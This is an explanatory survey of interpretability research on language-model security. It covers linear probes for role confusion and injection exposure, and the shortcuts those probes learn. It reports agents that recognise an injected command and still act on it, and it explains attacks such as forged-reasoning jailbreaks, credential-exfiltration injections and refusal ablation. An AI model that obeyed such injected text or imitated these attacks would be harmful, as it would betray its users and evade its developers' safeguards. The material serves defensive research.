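# Security vulnerabilities revealed by interpreting the internals of language models

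## How researchers look inside a language model, and what counts as a vulnerability

A language model is a neural network that reads text and computes how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next. Developers train it on very large collections of text, then train it further to follow instructions and to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it processes text. Because developers don't write the weights by hand, nobody knows in advance how the trained model will distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one, or an instruction from a quotation.

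In most safety tests, testers send text to a model and look at its answers. Interpretability researchers instead study the numbers that the network computes on the way to an answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a long survey of the field, defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of how a model computes its behaviour, rather than a record of which outputs follow which inputs. This approach is attractive for security because test prompts can expose weaknesses without ruling out others, and when a prompt gets past a safeguard, the answer gives little clue to which part of the network failed. How much studying the internals improves on this depends on what the researchers measured or changed.

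### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. Each list then goes through a stack of layers, and each layer changes it. A token's list at a given layer is called its activation at that layer. It is a vector, written h, with thousands of entries in a real model.

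Every layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens: for each token it computes a weight for every token up to that point, and then adds up what those tokens carry in proportion to the weights. That is how the activation for "bank" can come to differ between a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. The other part, a simple network known as a multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. Leaving out some rescaling steps, this gives

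h after layer L = starting vector + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_L + m_L)

where a is the output of the attention part of a layer and m the output of its MLP. The running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

Because the components' contributions are added together, researchers can measure any one component's contribution and remove it. This shared sum also matters for security, because the developer's instructions, the user's question and the text of a web page all enter the same stream as token vectors. Special marker tokens may separate them in the input, but any distinction the model later makes between them must be encoded in its activations.

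### Why a property can be a direction

A single entry of the vector, or a single neuron in an MLP, usually doesn't stand for one concept. Individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model encodes more properties than its vectors have entries. This could work because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles to each other. Each direction can carry a different property with little interference. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large models, and that neurons with several meanings can arise in other ways.

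The architecture also helps explain why directions matter. The attention and MLP parts of a layer each begin by multiplying the residual stream by matrices. Each row of such a matrix is a direction, and the multiplication computes how far the activation extends along it. So in a single step, a later component can pick up only projections onto directions. Nothing in the residual stream singles out the individual entries, so the useful directions can point anywhere.

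The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space. Projecting an activation onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to an activation pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version of the hypothesis, which covers only some concepts, but many counterexamples to the strong version, which covers all of them. The counterexamples include concepts better described as curved surfaces than as straight lines. They also warn that finding one direction that controls a behaviour, such as refusal, does not show that it is the model's only representation of that behaviour.

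### Three operations on one vector

To find a direction, researchers collect activations from texts that have a property and from texts that lack it. They can then train a small classifier to tell the groups apart, or subtract the average of one group from the average of the other. Either way they end up with a vector w, which they usually scale to length 1. Most of the experiments on refusal and on prompt injection rest on three things one can do with it:

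- A linear probe reads the property: p = sigmoid(w·h + b). The dot product w·h is the projection of the activation onto the direction, b is a fixed offset, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.
- Steering adds the direction: h' = h + αw, where α sets the strength.
- Ablation removes it: h' = h − (w·h)w.

Suppose a model has two numbers per token, with an activation h = (2, 1), w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1. The length of w is 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the probe gives sigmoid(2 − 1) = 0.73. Ablation subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) from h, while steering with α = 3 adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) to h.

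| | Activation | Projection onto w | Probe value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.73 |
| After ablation | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0.27 |
| After steering, α = 3 | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 | 0.98 |

Ablation subtracts a different amount from each activation so that all of them have a projection of zero. Every ablated activation then gets the same value, sigmoid(b) = 0.27, whatever the input was, so the 0.27 does not indicate a weak "no". Steering adds the same amount to each activation, which preserves the differences between them, so the two interventions can give different results on the same direction.

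Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Sparse autoencoders, patching and circuits

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require researchers to name a property in advance. It is a second network that researchers train to approximate each activation h as a weighted sum of directions d from a large learned dictionary, h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, with nearly all the coefficients z equal to zero. Training usually minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. Each dictionary entry is a feature, and researchers label it by reading the texts on which it is most active. These labels are not always reliable. According to Barez and colleagues, between 10 and 50 per cent of the features in a badly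 tuned autoencoder rarely or never become active, several features may encode the same concept, and a feature with a clear description may still have no effect on what the model does.

To test a component with activation patching, researchers run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copy the component's activation from one run into the other, and let the rest of the computation proceed. The component's effect is M in the unpatched run minus M in the patched run, where M is a measure of the output, such as the difference between the scores of two candidate next words. The copied activation is one the model computes for some input, unlike a steered activation with a large α. The method can also test a single connection between two components, but this requires many more runs.

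A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one computation. To find one, researchers can patch the connections one at a time and discard those whose effect falls below a threshold. They then disable the circuit to see whether the behaviour suffers, which would show that the circuit is necessary. They also replace everything outside it with activations from another input to see whether the behaviour survives, which would show that the circuit is sufficient. Real circuits seldom pass these tests cleanly. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour. That may be enough for a scientist, but a defender has to worry that an attack works through the part the circuit doesn't explain.

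### Attacks, and who can carry them out

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse, and the attacker is usually the user. *LLM Security* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, classifies jailbreaks as attacks on the finished model, along with data extraction and other attacks that need no access to training.

A prompt injection is untrusted text that gets a model to treat it as an instruction from someone with authority. The user may be the victim, as when someone asks an assistant to summarise a web page and the assistant follows an instruction written in the page. The instruction need not be one that the model would refuse; sending an e-mail is harmless when the right person asks for it. According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy of attacks published by NIST, the US standards institute, covers both direct injection and indirect injection,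 in which the text reaches the model through material that it processes.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears in the input. An attacker can plant it by secretly adding examples to the training data or by tampering with a model, or part of one, in the supply chain. NIST (2025) describes defences that inspect the trained model or try to reconstruct the trigger, and notes that most published defences were designed for image classifiers with fixed trigger patterns. It also cites a result showing that, without some assumption about the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature of the data.

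What an attacker can do depends mostly on their access to the model. An attacker who can only send text has to find words that produce the desired activations, while one who holds the weights can set the activations directly and remove any filters the developer has placed around the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also lists further training, steering, editing and pruning among the options. Some companies offer intermediate access by letting customers train a hosted model further without seeing its weights. *LLM Security* describes attacks on the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model. Although these attacks target the input, an attacker cannot carry them out through an ordinary chat window.

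Many interpretability results are interventions on a model's internals, which only someone who holds the weights can use directly as attacks. If ablating a direction stops a model from refusing, anyone who downloads that model can remove its refusals. For a hosted model, the same result is at most a clue about how refusal works, though that clue can be useful. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) compares attacks on weights and activations with text attacks across a range of safety methods, and finds that the success of some tampering attacks correlates with the success of text attacks that the evaluators had held back. Developers seem to make little use of tampering tests. One such test is adversarial fine-tuning, in which evaluators train the model further as an attacker would. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*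 found a report of this being done before release for only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

A vulnerability is a property of a model that lets an attacker with a specified level of access do something the developer or operator meant to prevent. Researchers usually measure it by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. An odd internal representation counts as a vulnerability only once someone shows how an attacker could exploit it.

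### Four grades of evidence

Studies that connect the inside of a model with a weakness make claims of quite different strength. Four grades keep them apart:

1. Reading: a probe can recover the property from the activations.
2. Control: changing the property in the activations changes what the model does.
3. Prediction: the internal finding tells researchers in advance which new attacks will succeed.
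4. Repair: changing the mechanism removes the weakness, and new attacks on the repaired model fail too.

Showing that a property controls a model's behaviour requires an intervention, and either outcome is easy to over-interpret. If ablating the property changes nothing, the model may still use it, since a second copy or another path through the network can take over. If steering changes behaviour, the added vector may have altered several properties at once, or worked through a path that the model never uses on normal text. Barez and colleagues therefore accept successful steering as evidence of causal influence, but not as an explanation of the behaviour.

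To test whether a finding about a model's internals can predict vulnerabilities, researchers need attacks that played no part in the original finding. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, Peng, Deng and colleagues (2026) used the internal concepts of three open models to work out which kinds of framing weaken refusal. They report that these framings raised the average success rate of existing jailbreak methods by up to 18.2 percentage points and also worked on closed models.

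Repair is the hardest to show. Barez and colleagues point out that a correct and causally tested account of a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour, because other components may compensate when researchers disable the first ones, and because methods for erasing a concept can leave part of it that the right prompt can still reach. These failures can be hard to notice, since a steering vector that has stopped working raises no error. Researchers therefore have to test a repair against attackers who know about it, because testing it again on the old attacks proves little. The grades also do not always build on one another. NIST lists pruning, retraining and fine-tuning as ways to clean a model that has a backdoor, and any of these might work without anyone having understood what was wrong.

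### Why reading a property does not show that the model uses it

Research on probes has been most careful about the step from reading to control, partly because early results looked too good. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe's high accuracy reflects what the model represents or what the probe itself has learned. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the internals of ELMo, a language model that predates the wide use of transformers. They then created a second task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels, which it kept in every context. Because these labels are meaningless, a probe can do well only by memorising which label goes with each word. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and they define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task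 minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control task, which used random labels. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer could have learned almost any labelling. On a second task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, that probe scored slightly higher on random labels (93.0 per cent) than on real ones (92.3 per cent).

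Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse a conclusion about where a model holds information. Part-of-speech accuracy was slightly higher at ELMo's first layer than at its second (97.2 versus 96.6), but selectivity was higher at the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer mainly makes it easier to identify which word is present, which can raise a probe's accuracy. The same problem could affect any study that chooses the "best" layer for detecting an attack by accuracy alone.

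Belinkov (2021) concludes in *Probing Classifiers* that non-linear probes may reach high accuracy by memorising surface patterns, and adds that even random features carry a good deal of information that a probe can decode. Control tasks, however, rely on the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested this by replacing the trained language model with one that had random weights. Accuracy on the control task fell substantially, so the representation also contributes. Selectivity is still a useful warning sign, but it does not cleanly measure the probe's own contribution.

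Random labels also fail to catch the problem that matters most for security, which is that a probe can rely on a shortcut. If a probe is trained to separate jailbreaks from ordinary questions, and the jailbreaks in its training data happen to be longer and stranger, it could score almost perfectly by detecting length and strangeness, then miss a short, plain jailbreak. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model saw benchmark questions during training, has the same problem because its two sets of questions also differ in wording. It therefore requires a second control alongside the random labels, the strongest classifier that can be built from the surface differences alone, and counts only what the probe achieves beyond that. A failed probe shows only that this kind of probe could not find the property at this point in the network.

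Even if a probe passes all of these controls, the model may not use the property that the probe detects. In the two-number example, suppose the next layer depends on the activation only through the direction u = (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to w. The projection of (2, 1) onto u is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, and it remains 1 after ablating w or steering along it. Ablation lowers the probe value from 0.73 to 0.27 and steering raises it to 0.98, but the next layer computes the same result in each case. Ablating w can also change behaviour when the next layer responds to a different property that merely overlaps with w. For example, if the layer depends only on the first number, ablation reduces its input from 2 to 0.8. Small overlaps of this kind are to be expected in a model that packs many properties into nearly perpendicular directions.

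For some purposes, reading a model's activations is enough. Barez and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) could detect when a model's planted backdoor had been triggered, with an AUROC above 0.99. They did this using a direction in the activations, computed from simple contrasting prompts that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute the result to the large distance between triggered and untriggered activations, which means that many different directions separate them. This makes detection easier, but it also means that the direction they used may play no part in producing the behaviour.

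## Probe studies of prompt injection

A prompt injection passes untrusted text off as an order from someone with authority, so researchers can probe a model's activations for the source it assigns to each piece of text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built such probes in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* and found that the assigned source depends far more on how a text sounds than on where it came from.

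### Role tags and privilege

Role tags are marker tokens that the provider's software puts around each kind of text in a model's input. System text holds the developer's instructions, user text holds the user's requests, and tool text holds content from searches, files or web pages. The model's own output is divided into the reasoning it writes before answering, often called its chain of thought, and the assistant text that the user sees. Users of a hosted model normally can't type a real tag, because the provider's software converts what they type into ordinary characters.

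Each role has a level of privilege. Developers train models to prioritize system text over user text, and to use tool text as information without obeying it. Reasoning also has privilege, because a model would gain nothing from reasoning if it reopened every conclusion it reached. A prompt injection is text in a low-privilege role that gains the authority of a higher-privilege one.

Ye and colleagues, following Wang and colleagues (2025), distinguish two ways a model could resist an injection. It could represent a web page as tool text and ignore any command in it, however the attacker words it. Or it could have learned in training that requests to upload a file of passwords are usually attacks, which helps only against attacks that resemble the ones in training. Both lead to the same refusal, so it is hard to tell them apart by testing the model's answers.

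### Training a probe on the tags alone

A role probe trained on real conversations could learn to identify roles by writing style instead of by tags, because text in user tags also reads like a user's writing and text in reasoning tags also reads like reasoning.

Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and wrapped every passage in each of the five kinds of tag. This gave 1,250 sequences, or about 1.28 million tokens. The words are identical in all five copies, so the copies differ only in their tags. They left out the activations of the tags and added filler text so that a probe could not infer the role from position in the sequence. This design removes the shortcut of inferring the role from the words, whereas Hewitt and Liang's random labels detect a probe that memorises.

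With five roles, the sigmoid of a yes-or-no probe becomes a formula that divides one unit of probability among the roles:

P(role r | h) = exp(w_r·h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s·h + b_s)

Here h is a token's activation, each role has its own direction w and offset b, and the sum runs over all roles. Ye and colleagues call the probability for the reasoning role "CoTness" and the one for the user role "Userness". This section calls the probabilities the reasoning score, user score, tool score and so on. The researchers accepted a probe only if it also identified the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations that it had not been trained on.

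### One conversation, tagged three ways

In their main demonstration, Ye and colleagues ran a short conversation about growing tomatoes through gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters. They ran the same words three times, once with correct tags, once with no tags, and once with everything inside user tags. The table gives the average score of each kind of text for its original role.

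| Text written as | Correct tags | No tags | All tagged as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User messages | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant replies | 96% | 92% | 92% |

Removing the tags hardly changed the scores, so the probe was not detecting tags alone. In the last run, all the text was labelled as the user's, but the reasoning-style passages had a user score of only 2 per cent. Ye and colleagues conclude that tags and style shift the activations along the same direction, and that style shifts them further.

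I would read "the same direction" a little loosely, in line with a footnote in the paper that refers to overlapping projections. A linear probe can't separate one shared feature from two features whose directions overlap. The scores also have to add up to 1, with no score for "none of these roles", so the probe has to assign untagged text to some role. Neither point explains why it picks the right role so reliably.

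The pattern held in a larger test of 200 conversations on four open models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Ye and colleagues put real users' text inside tool tags, where a command that an attacker had hidden in a web page would also appear. The user score stayed between 76 and 88 per cent, and the tool score stayed below 20. Assistant-style text in tool tags kept an assistant score of 85 to 98 per cent. The tags had some effect. On gpt-oss-20b, for example, the user score of user text fell from 99.7 per cent in the correct tags to 87.6 per cent in tool tags, but a working boundary would have reduced it to zero.

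### Forged reasoning

If text can gain a role's authority just by sounding like that role, an attacker should imitate the most trusted role available. Ye and colleagues tested this with an attack they call CoT Forgery. The attacker has a second language model write a short passage that imitates the target's reasoning and concludes that the request is allowed, then appends the passage to the request. The attack needs no access to weights, and the researchers tried it only once per request.

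Forged reasoning succeeded about 60 per cent of the time on average against six OpenAI models on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests. The rate was above 80 per cent for the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and between 17 and 52 per cent for the three GPT-5 models. The bare requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded 0 to 4 per cent of the time, although the jailbreak figures come from OpenAI's documentation and not from the same runs. On models from three other companies, forged reasoning succeeded 92 per cent of the time for GLM-4.6, 84 per cent for Kimi-K2 and 74 per cent for MiniMax-M2.

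The agent version of the test comes closer to how an injection would reach a real user. An agent with command-line access had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to send a file of credentials to an outside server. Over 100 pages, a plain injected command succeeded 0 to 2 per cent of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded 26 per cent. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56 and 70 per cent on every model.

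Two variations help to explain why the attack works. In one, the forged passage gave an absurd reason for complying, such as the colour of the user's shirt. The attack still succeeded 60 per cent of the time, against 63 per cent for plausible reasons, so the quality of the argument hardly matters. In the other, a language model rewrote each forgery in ordinary prose but kept the argument, and the success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent. Ye and colleagues then changed one aspect of the style at a time. Turning the sentence fragments into full sentences lowered the rate to 26 per cent, and replacing a single two-word phrase typical of the models' reasoning lowered it to 42 per cent.

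The probe scores on gpt-oss-20b varied with the style. Forged passages had an average reasoning score of 79 per cent, higher than the 68 per cent for the model's genuine reasoning, while the rewritten ones averaged 29 per cent. When the researchers pooled 626 attempts of both kinds and grouped them by score, 9 per cent of the attempts in the lowest group succeeded, compared with 90 per cent in the highest.

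Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell wrote in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (2026, last updated in June) that leading closed models can now mostly resist forged reasoning. They suspect that the newer models have memorised the attack, learning to discount text that resembles their own reasoning without getting any better at identifying its source. This is still a guess, because they have no probe results from closed models to support it.

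### The same command, presented as different roles

Ordinary injections imitate a user, and users have no common style that a researcher could strip out. For these attacks, Ye and colleagues kept the wording of the injected command fixed and changed only the text around it. They wrote 212 versions of the surrounding text. Some stated explicitly who was speaking, some borrowed the formatting of other companies' chat models, and some contained no hint of a role. The researchers then measured the user score on the words of the command alone.

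Frames that declared the user role made up 24 per cent of the set but all of the top 5 per cent by user score. An attacker who can't produce a real user tag can therefore get part of its effect by claiming the user role in the text.

Ye and colleagues then ran 1,000 attempts against an agent built on gpt-oss-20b. The attack succeeded 2 per cent of the time in the group with the lowest user scores and 70 per cent of the time in the group with the highest, with an almost steady rise between them. The score is available before the model has produced a single token of its answer. To check that it adds something to the frame's stated role, they fitted a logistic regression:

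log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × user score + 0.84 (if the frame declares the user role) − 0.64 (if it declares the tool role)

The baseline is a frame that declares the assistant role. With this frame and the same command, a user score of 0.1 gives log-odds of −1.56, or a 17 per cent chance of success, while a score of 0.5 gives log-odds of 0.85, or a 70 per cent chance.

### System text loses its status with position

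The same probes offer evidence on why models often follow a user's instruction over the developer's when the two conflict. Ye and colleagues removed all tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens into the sequence. That prompt had a system score of about 5 per cent. Untagged text at the very start of the sequence scored close to 100 per cent, though it was not a system prompt. Even when a system prompt was in its proper place at the start, its score fell quickly from one token to the next.

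The training copies had matched positions, so the link between position and the system role must come from the model. It plausibly arises because gpt-oss-20b's input always starts with a system prompt, so position almost perfectly predicts the role during training. In practice, if a developer writes a long system prompt, the model may stop representing the later rules as the developer's.

The scores also helped to predict which instruction the model would follow when the system and user instructions conflicted. On 160 such prompts, the ratio of system score to user score predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens and 0.52 for shuffled labels. The prediction was still far from perfect, and Ye and colleagues tested it only on gpt-oss-20b. They warn that training on system prompts differs a lot between models.

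### Does role confusion cause the attacks to succeed?

None of these experiments directly changes the model's representation of a role. They change the text, and both the probe score and the success rate change as a result. One could object that the two share a cause, and that the direction found by the probe has no effect on the model's behavior.

Charles Ye, the first author, answered this online under the name charlescye, in reply to someone who had tried steering and patching. He agreed with much of it, writing that the probes' directions are downstream measurements of a role feature and not the vector that drives behaviour. His team got some promising early results from steering, but the results weren't robust and the team did not take it much further. The paper claims that role confusion causes injections to succeed, which could be true even if the probe's direction is only a symptom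 of the confusion.

His argument for that claim uses a method from econometrics. When researchers can't set a cause directly, they can look for an instrument, something that shifts the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Here the instrument is the frame around the command. Success can't cause the score, because the model produces its answer after the measurement. A hidden third factor would have to follow the true tags when the words stay fixed, respond to a false claim about who is speaking, and influence whether the model complies. According to charlescye, any realistic factor that does all this is the role itself or a part of it.

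I find this only half convincing. An instrument must affect the outcome only through the suspected cause, and a frame that declares the text to be a user's might also make the command read more like an instruction, or less like the attacks in the model's training data. If frames worked only through role confusion, and the probe measured it well, the declared role should stop mattering once the paper's regression includes the user score. It still matters somewhat, with p-values of 0.025 for the user role and 0.043 for the tool role. Either the probe is a noisy measure of the role or the frames also work in some other way. One could also count "reads like an instruction" as part of the user role, which would save the argument but make its claim vaguer. The difference matters for repairs, since teaching a model to track sources is a different job from teaching it to spot instructions.

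The forged-reasoning experiment is weaker on this point, as its author acknowledges, because rewriting a passage in plain prose changes many things at once. He also concedes that the reasoning score does not predict success well among forgeries of the same style, so much of the rise from 9 to 90 per cent probably comes from the contrast between styled and rewritten text.

Probes provide good evidence of role confusion, and on one model it predicts which attacks will succeed. Nobody has yet shown that altering the representation itself controls the model's behavior. The probing covers only open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and all 1,000 agent attempts used the smallest of these, whose roles are unusually easy to separate. The researchers attacked the GPT-5 models but could not probe their internals.

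### Registering an injection and acting on it anyway

A simpler property to probe for is exposure, meaning that the model has just read an injection, whether or not it obeys it. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for exposure on eight open models, ranging from one with 2 billion parameters to Kimi-K3, with 2.8 trillion. They recorded agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as banking and booking travel. They labelled each moment just before an agent acted as positive if the latest tool result contained an injection.

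Dong and colleagues trained the probes on 8 combinations of task area, attack and agent instructions, and tested them on 16 combinations in which all three were new. AUROCs ranged from 0.934 to 0.979, compared with averages of 0.46 to 0.59 for random directions. The AUROCs are slightly inflated because, for each model, they come from the layer that did best on the test data. Even so, they show that such a signal exists at a scale that the role probes never reached.

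The signal does not protect the model, which Dong and colleagues call a gap between knowledge and action. Qwen3-8B had the highest attack success rate of the eight models, 24.1 per cent of the runs in which an injection appeared, even though its probe was one of the best, with an AUROC of 0.976. The probe for GLM-5.2 reached 0.949, and attacks on that model succeeded only 0.4 per cent of the time. The signal was also present in two Qwen models before their developers had trained them to follow instructions, with AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945.

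In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) took 634 moments at which Qwen3-8B had read an injection and the probe had flagged it, and had another model grade the written reasoning that followed. In 47.0 per cent of the cases, Qwen3-8B explicitly named the risk but still took an action that did nothing to guard against it. In another 30.9 per cent, its reasoning never mentioned the risk. These are hard cases from the most vulnerable model tested, so the percentages won't carry over to other models, but they do show that an agent isn't necessarily safe once it has noticed an attack.

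Dong and colleagues then used the probe to defend the model. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the software starts the model's reasoning with a short warning about injections. On the eight hardest settings, the attack success rate fell from 47.2 to 2.9 per cent on Qwen3-8B and from 34.6 per cent to zero on Qwen3.5-27B. The main benefit of the probe is that it avoids disrupting ordinary tasks. On Qwen3-8B, issuing the warning at every step cut the success rate on clean tasks from 65.6 to 54.3 per cent, while with the probe it was 69.1 per cent. How much the defence needs access to the activations depends on the model. A plain reminder attached to every tool result cut the attack success rate to 0.1 per cent on Qwen3.5-27B, with almost the same performance on clean tasks, but left it at 18.2 per cent on Qwen3-8B.

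The probes also detected injections that a language model had rewritten repeatedly until they worked, with AUROCs of 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B. However, these injections were selected only for success against the agent, and an attacker who knows about the probe would also select for evading it.

### Five internal signals on the same attacks

By October 2026 there were several ways to look for an injection in a model's internals, each with good results on its own data. Gupta and Tembey, who work at the security company Operant AI, adapted five of them to a common test on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Two of the five are the role probe and the exposure probe. The role probe here measured how far the untrusted text resembled system text, where Ye and colleagues had measured resemblance to a user. The other three are these:

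- PIShield is a linear probe on the activation of the prompt's last token. Its training task is to separate clean prompts from injected ones.
- Attention Tracker needs no probe. Each attention part of a transformer consists of several heads, which compute their attention weights separately, and in some heads the weight moves from the user's instruction to the injected one during an attack. The score rises as attention to the trusted instruction falls.
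- The Jacobian lens translates activations into words that the model might go on to produce, and a probe then looks for words related to attacks.

For each model, Gupta and Tembey used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts in the same format. They had every answer judged automatically twice and counted an attack as successful only if the model had materially carried out the injected instructions. The attacks succeeded 800 times on Qwen and 569 times on Gemma. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each group of attacks from the harmless prompts.

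| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker, the exposure probe and the role probe do better on attacks that succeed, and PIShield and the Jacobian lens do better on attacks that fail. The order is the same on both models. An overall AUROC would hide this difference because it averages the AUROCs for successful and failed attacks, weighted by the number of attacks in each group. On Qwen, 40 per cent of the attacks succeeded, so Attention Tracker's overall AUROC is 0.4 × 0.949 + 0.6 × 0.691 = 0.79, and PIShield's is 0.4 × 0.637 + 0.6 × 0.898 = 0.79. The two scores are the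 same, although PIShield is much worse at detecting the attacks that do damage.

Gupta and Tembey explain the split by what each method measures. PIShield learned to recognise that an injection is present. Blatant injections give a strong signal, but the model can easily reject them, so PIShield gives its highest scores to attacks that fail. For the model to obey an injected command, its attention components have to carry information from the untrusted text into its answer. Attention Tracker measures something close to that transfer. The role probe measures whether the model treats the text as having authority, which is also closer to obedience than to the mere presence of an injection.

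The exposure probe fits this account badly. Like PIShield, it is trained on labels for the presence of an injection and reads the model's state just before it answers, yet it is in the other group. Gupta and Tembey allow that differences in wording, length or type of attack may explain some of the pattern. The construction of their test set is a specific concern. To get enough successful attacks, they replaced some failed ones with strengthened versions, all made with one recipe that adds a claim of authority. These make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma (41 per cent), and a signal that responds to the added claim would look like a detector of success. On Qwen they are only 53 of 800, so the recipe can't explain the split there.

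A cleaner test leaves out the harmless prompts and asks whether a score separates successful attacks from failed ones. Gupta and Tembey cite such a test from BASIS, concurrent work by Qin and colleagues. A probe for the presence of an injection had an AUROC of 1.000 on six models, but among attacks alone it predicted success with an AUROC of only 0.707. A probe trained on success itself reached 0.953, so the activations contain information about success that the presence probe mostly misses. Dong and colleagues found eventual success harder to predict than exposure on Qwen3-8B, with AUROCs of 0.825 to 0.891 for probes trained on success and 0.959 to 0.976 for exposure.

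### What an injection probe may have learned instead

All these comparisons assume that a probe trained to detect injections responds to the injections themselves. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested this assumption with linear probes trained on the activations of four open models, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 harmful and harmless prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, as is usual. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin left out one whole dataset at a time and tested on it. Across the four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

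The reason seems to be that a classifier can recognise which dataset a prompt came from. One did so with 96.6 per cent accuracy, using the prompt's sparse autoencoder features. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising one of these datasets is enough to label its prompts. That can't be the whole explanation, because a gap of 12.5 points remained on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

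Fomin also measured which features the probe uses as shortcuts. For feature j, let w_j be its weight in the full probe and w_j^(−i) its weight after retraining without dataset i. The retention of the feature is

r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

A retention near 1 means the feature stays important whichever dataset is left out. If a feature's weight drops from 2.0 to 0.3 when one dataset is left out, its retention is 0.15, and the feature was mostly a marker for that dataset. Between 28 and 44 per cent of the most important features were shortcuts in this sense. Standard remedies such as reweighting the examples did not close the gap.

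Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, found that a probe relied on simpler shortcuts in an agent that reads web pages from screenshots. The probe separated pages with a malicious banner from clean pages with an AUROC of 0.998. It scored the same when they replaced the banner's text with gibberish of the same length, in the same font, colour and place. Its AUROC for separating malicious banners from gibberish ones was 0.489, no better than guessing. For separating malicious banners from ones with a harmless instruction, it was 0.718, so the probe may have picked up a little of the meaning. The probe also separated malicious banners from blank ones almost perfectly, so it was not responding to just any rectangle on the screen.

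For injections in the text of a page or a tool result, Li and colleagues compared the probe with a classifier that used only four numbers: the step, the length of the task, the length of the prompt, and the change in length from the clean version of the same page. The classifier reached an AUROC of 1.000, while the probe reached 0.705 and 0.771. Only the injected pages had become longer, which made them easy to identify, and a defender in live use would have no clean version for comparison. Still, because a classifier that ignored content scored perfectly, the test could not show that the probe responds to content. The study was also small, with one model of 7 billion parameters and 80 recorded tasks, 20 of them in the test set.

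Dong and colleagues respond directly to this study. With little training data, their probe also learned shortcuts and was less accurate on new settings than on the training set. The gap narrowed as they added data, and a probe trained on AgentDojo reached 0.965 on two other benchmarks. This is good evidence against shortcuts specific to one dataset. But more data can't remove a shortcut that every dataset shares, and nearly all of them use inserted text that gives the assistant an order.

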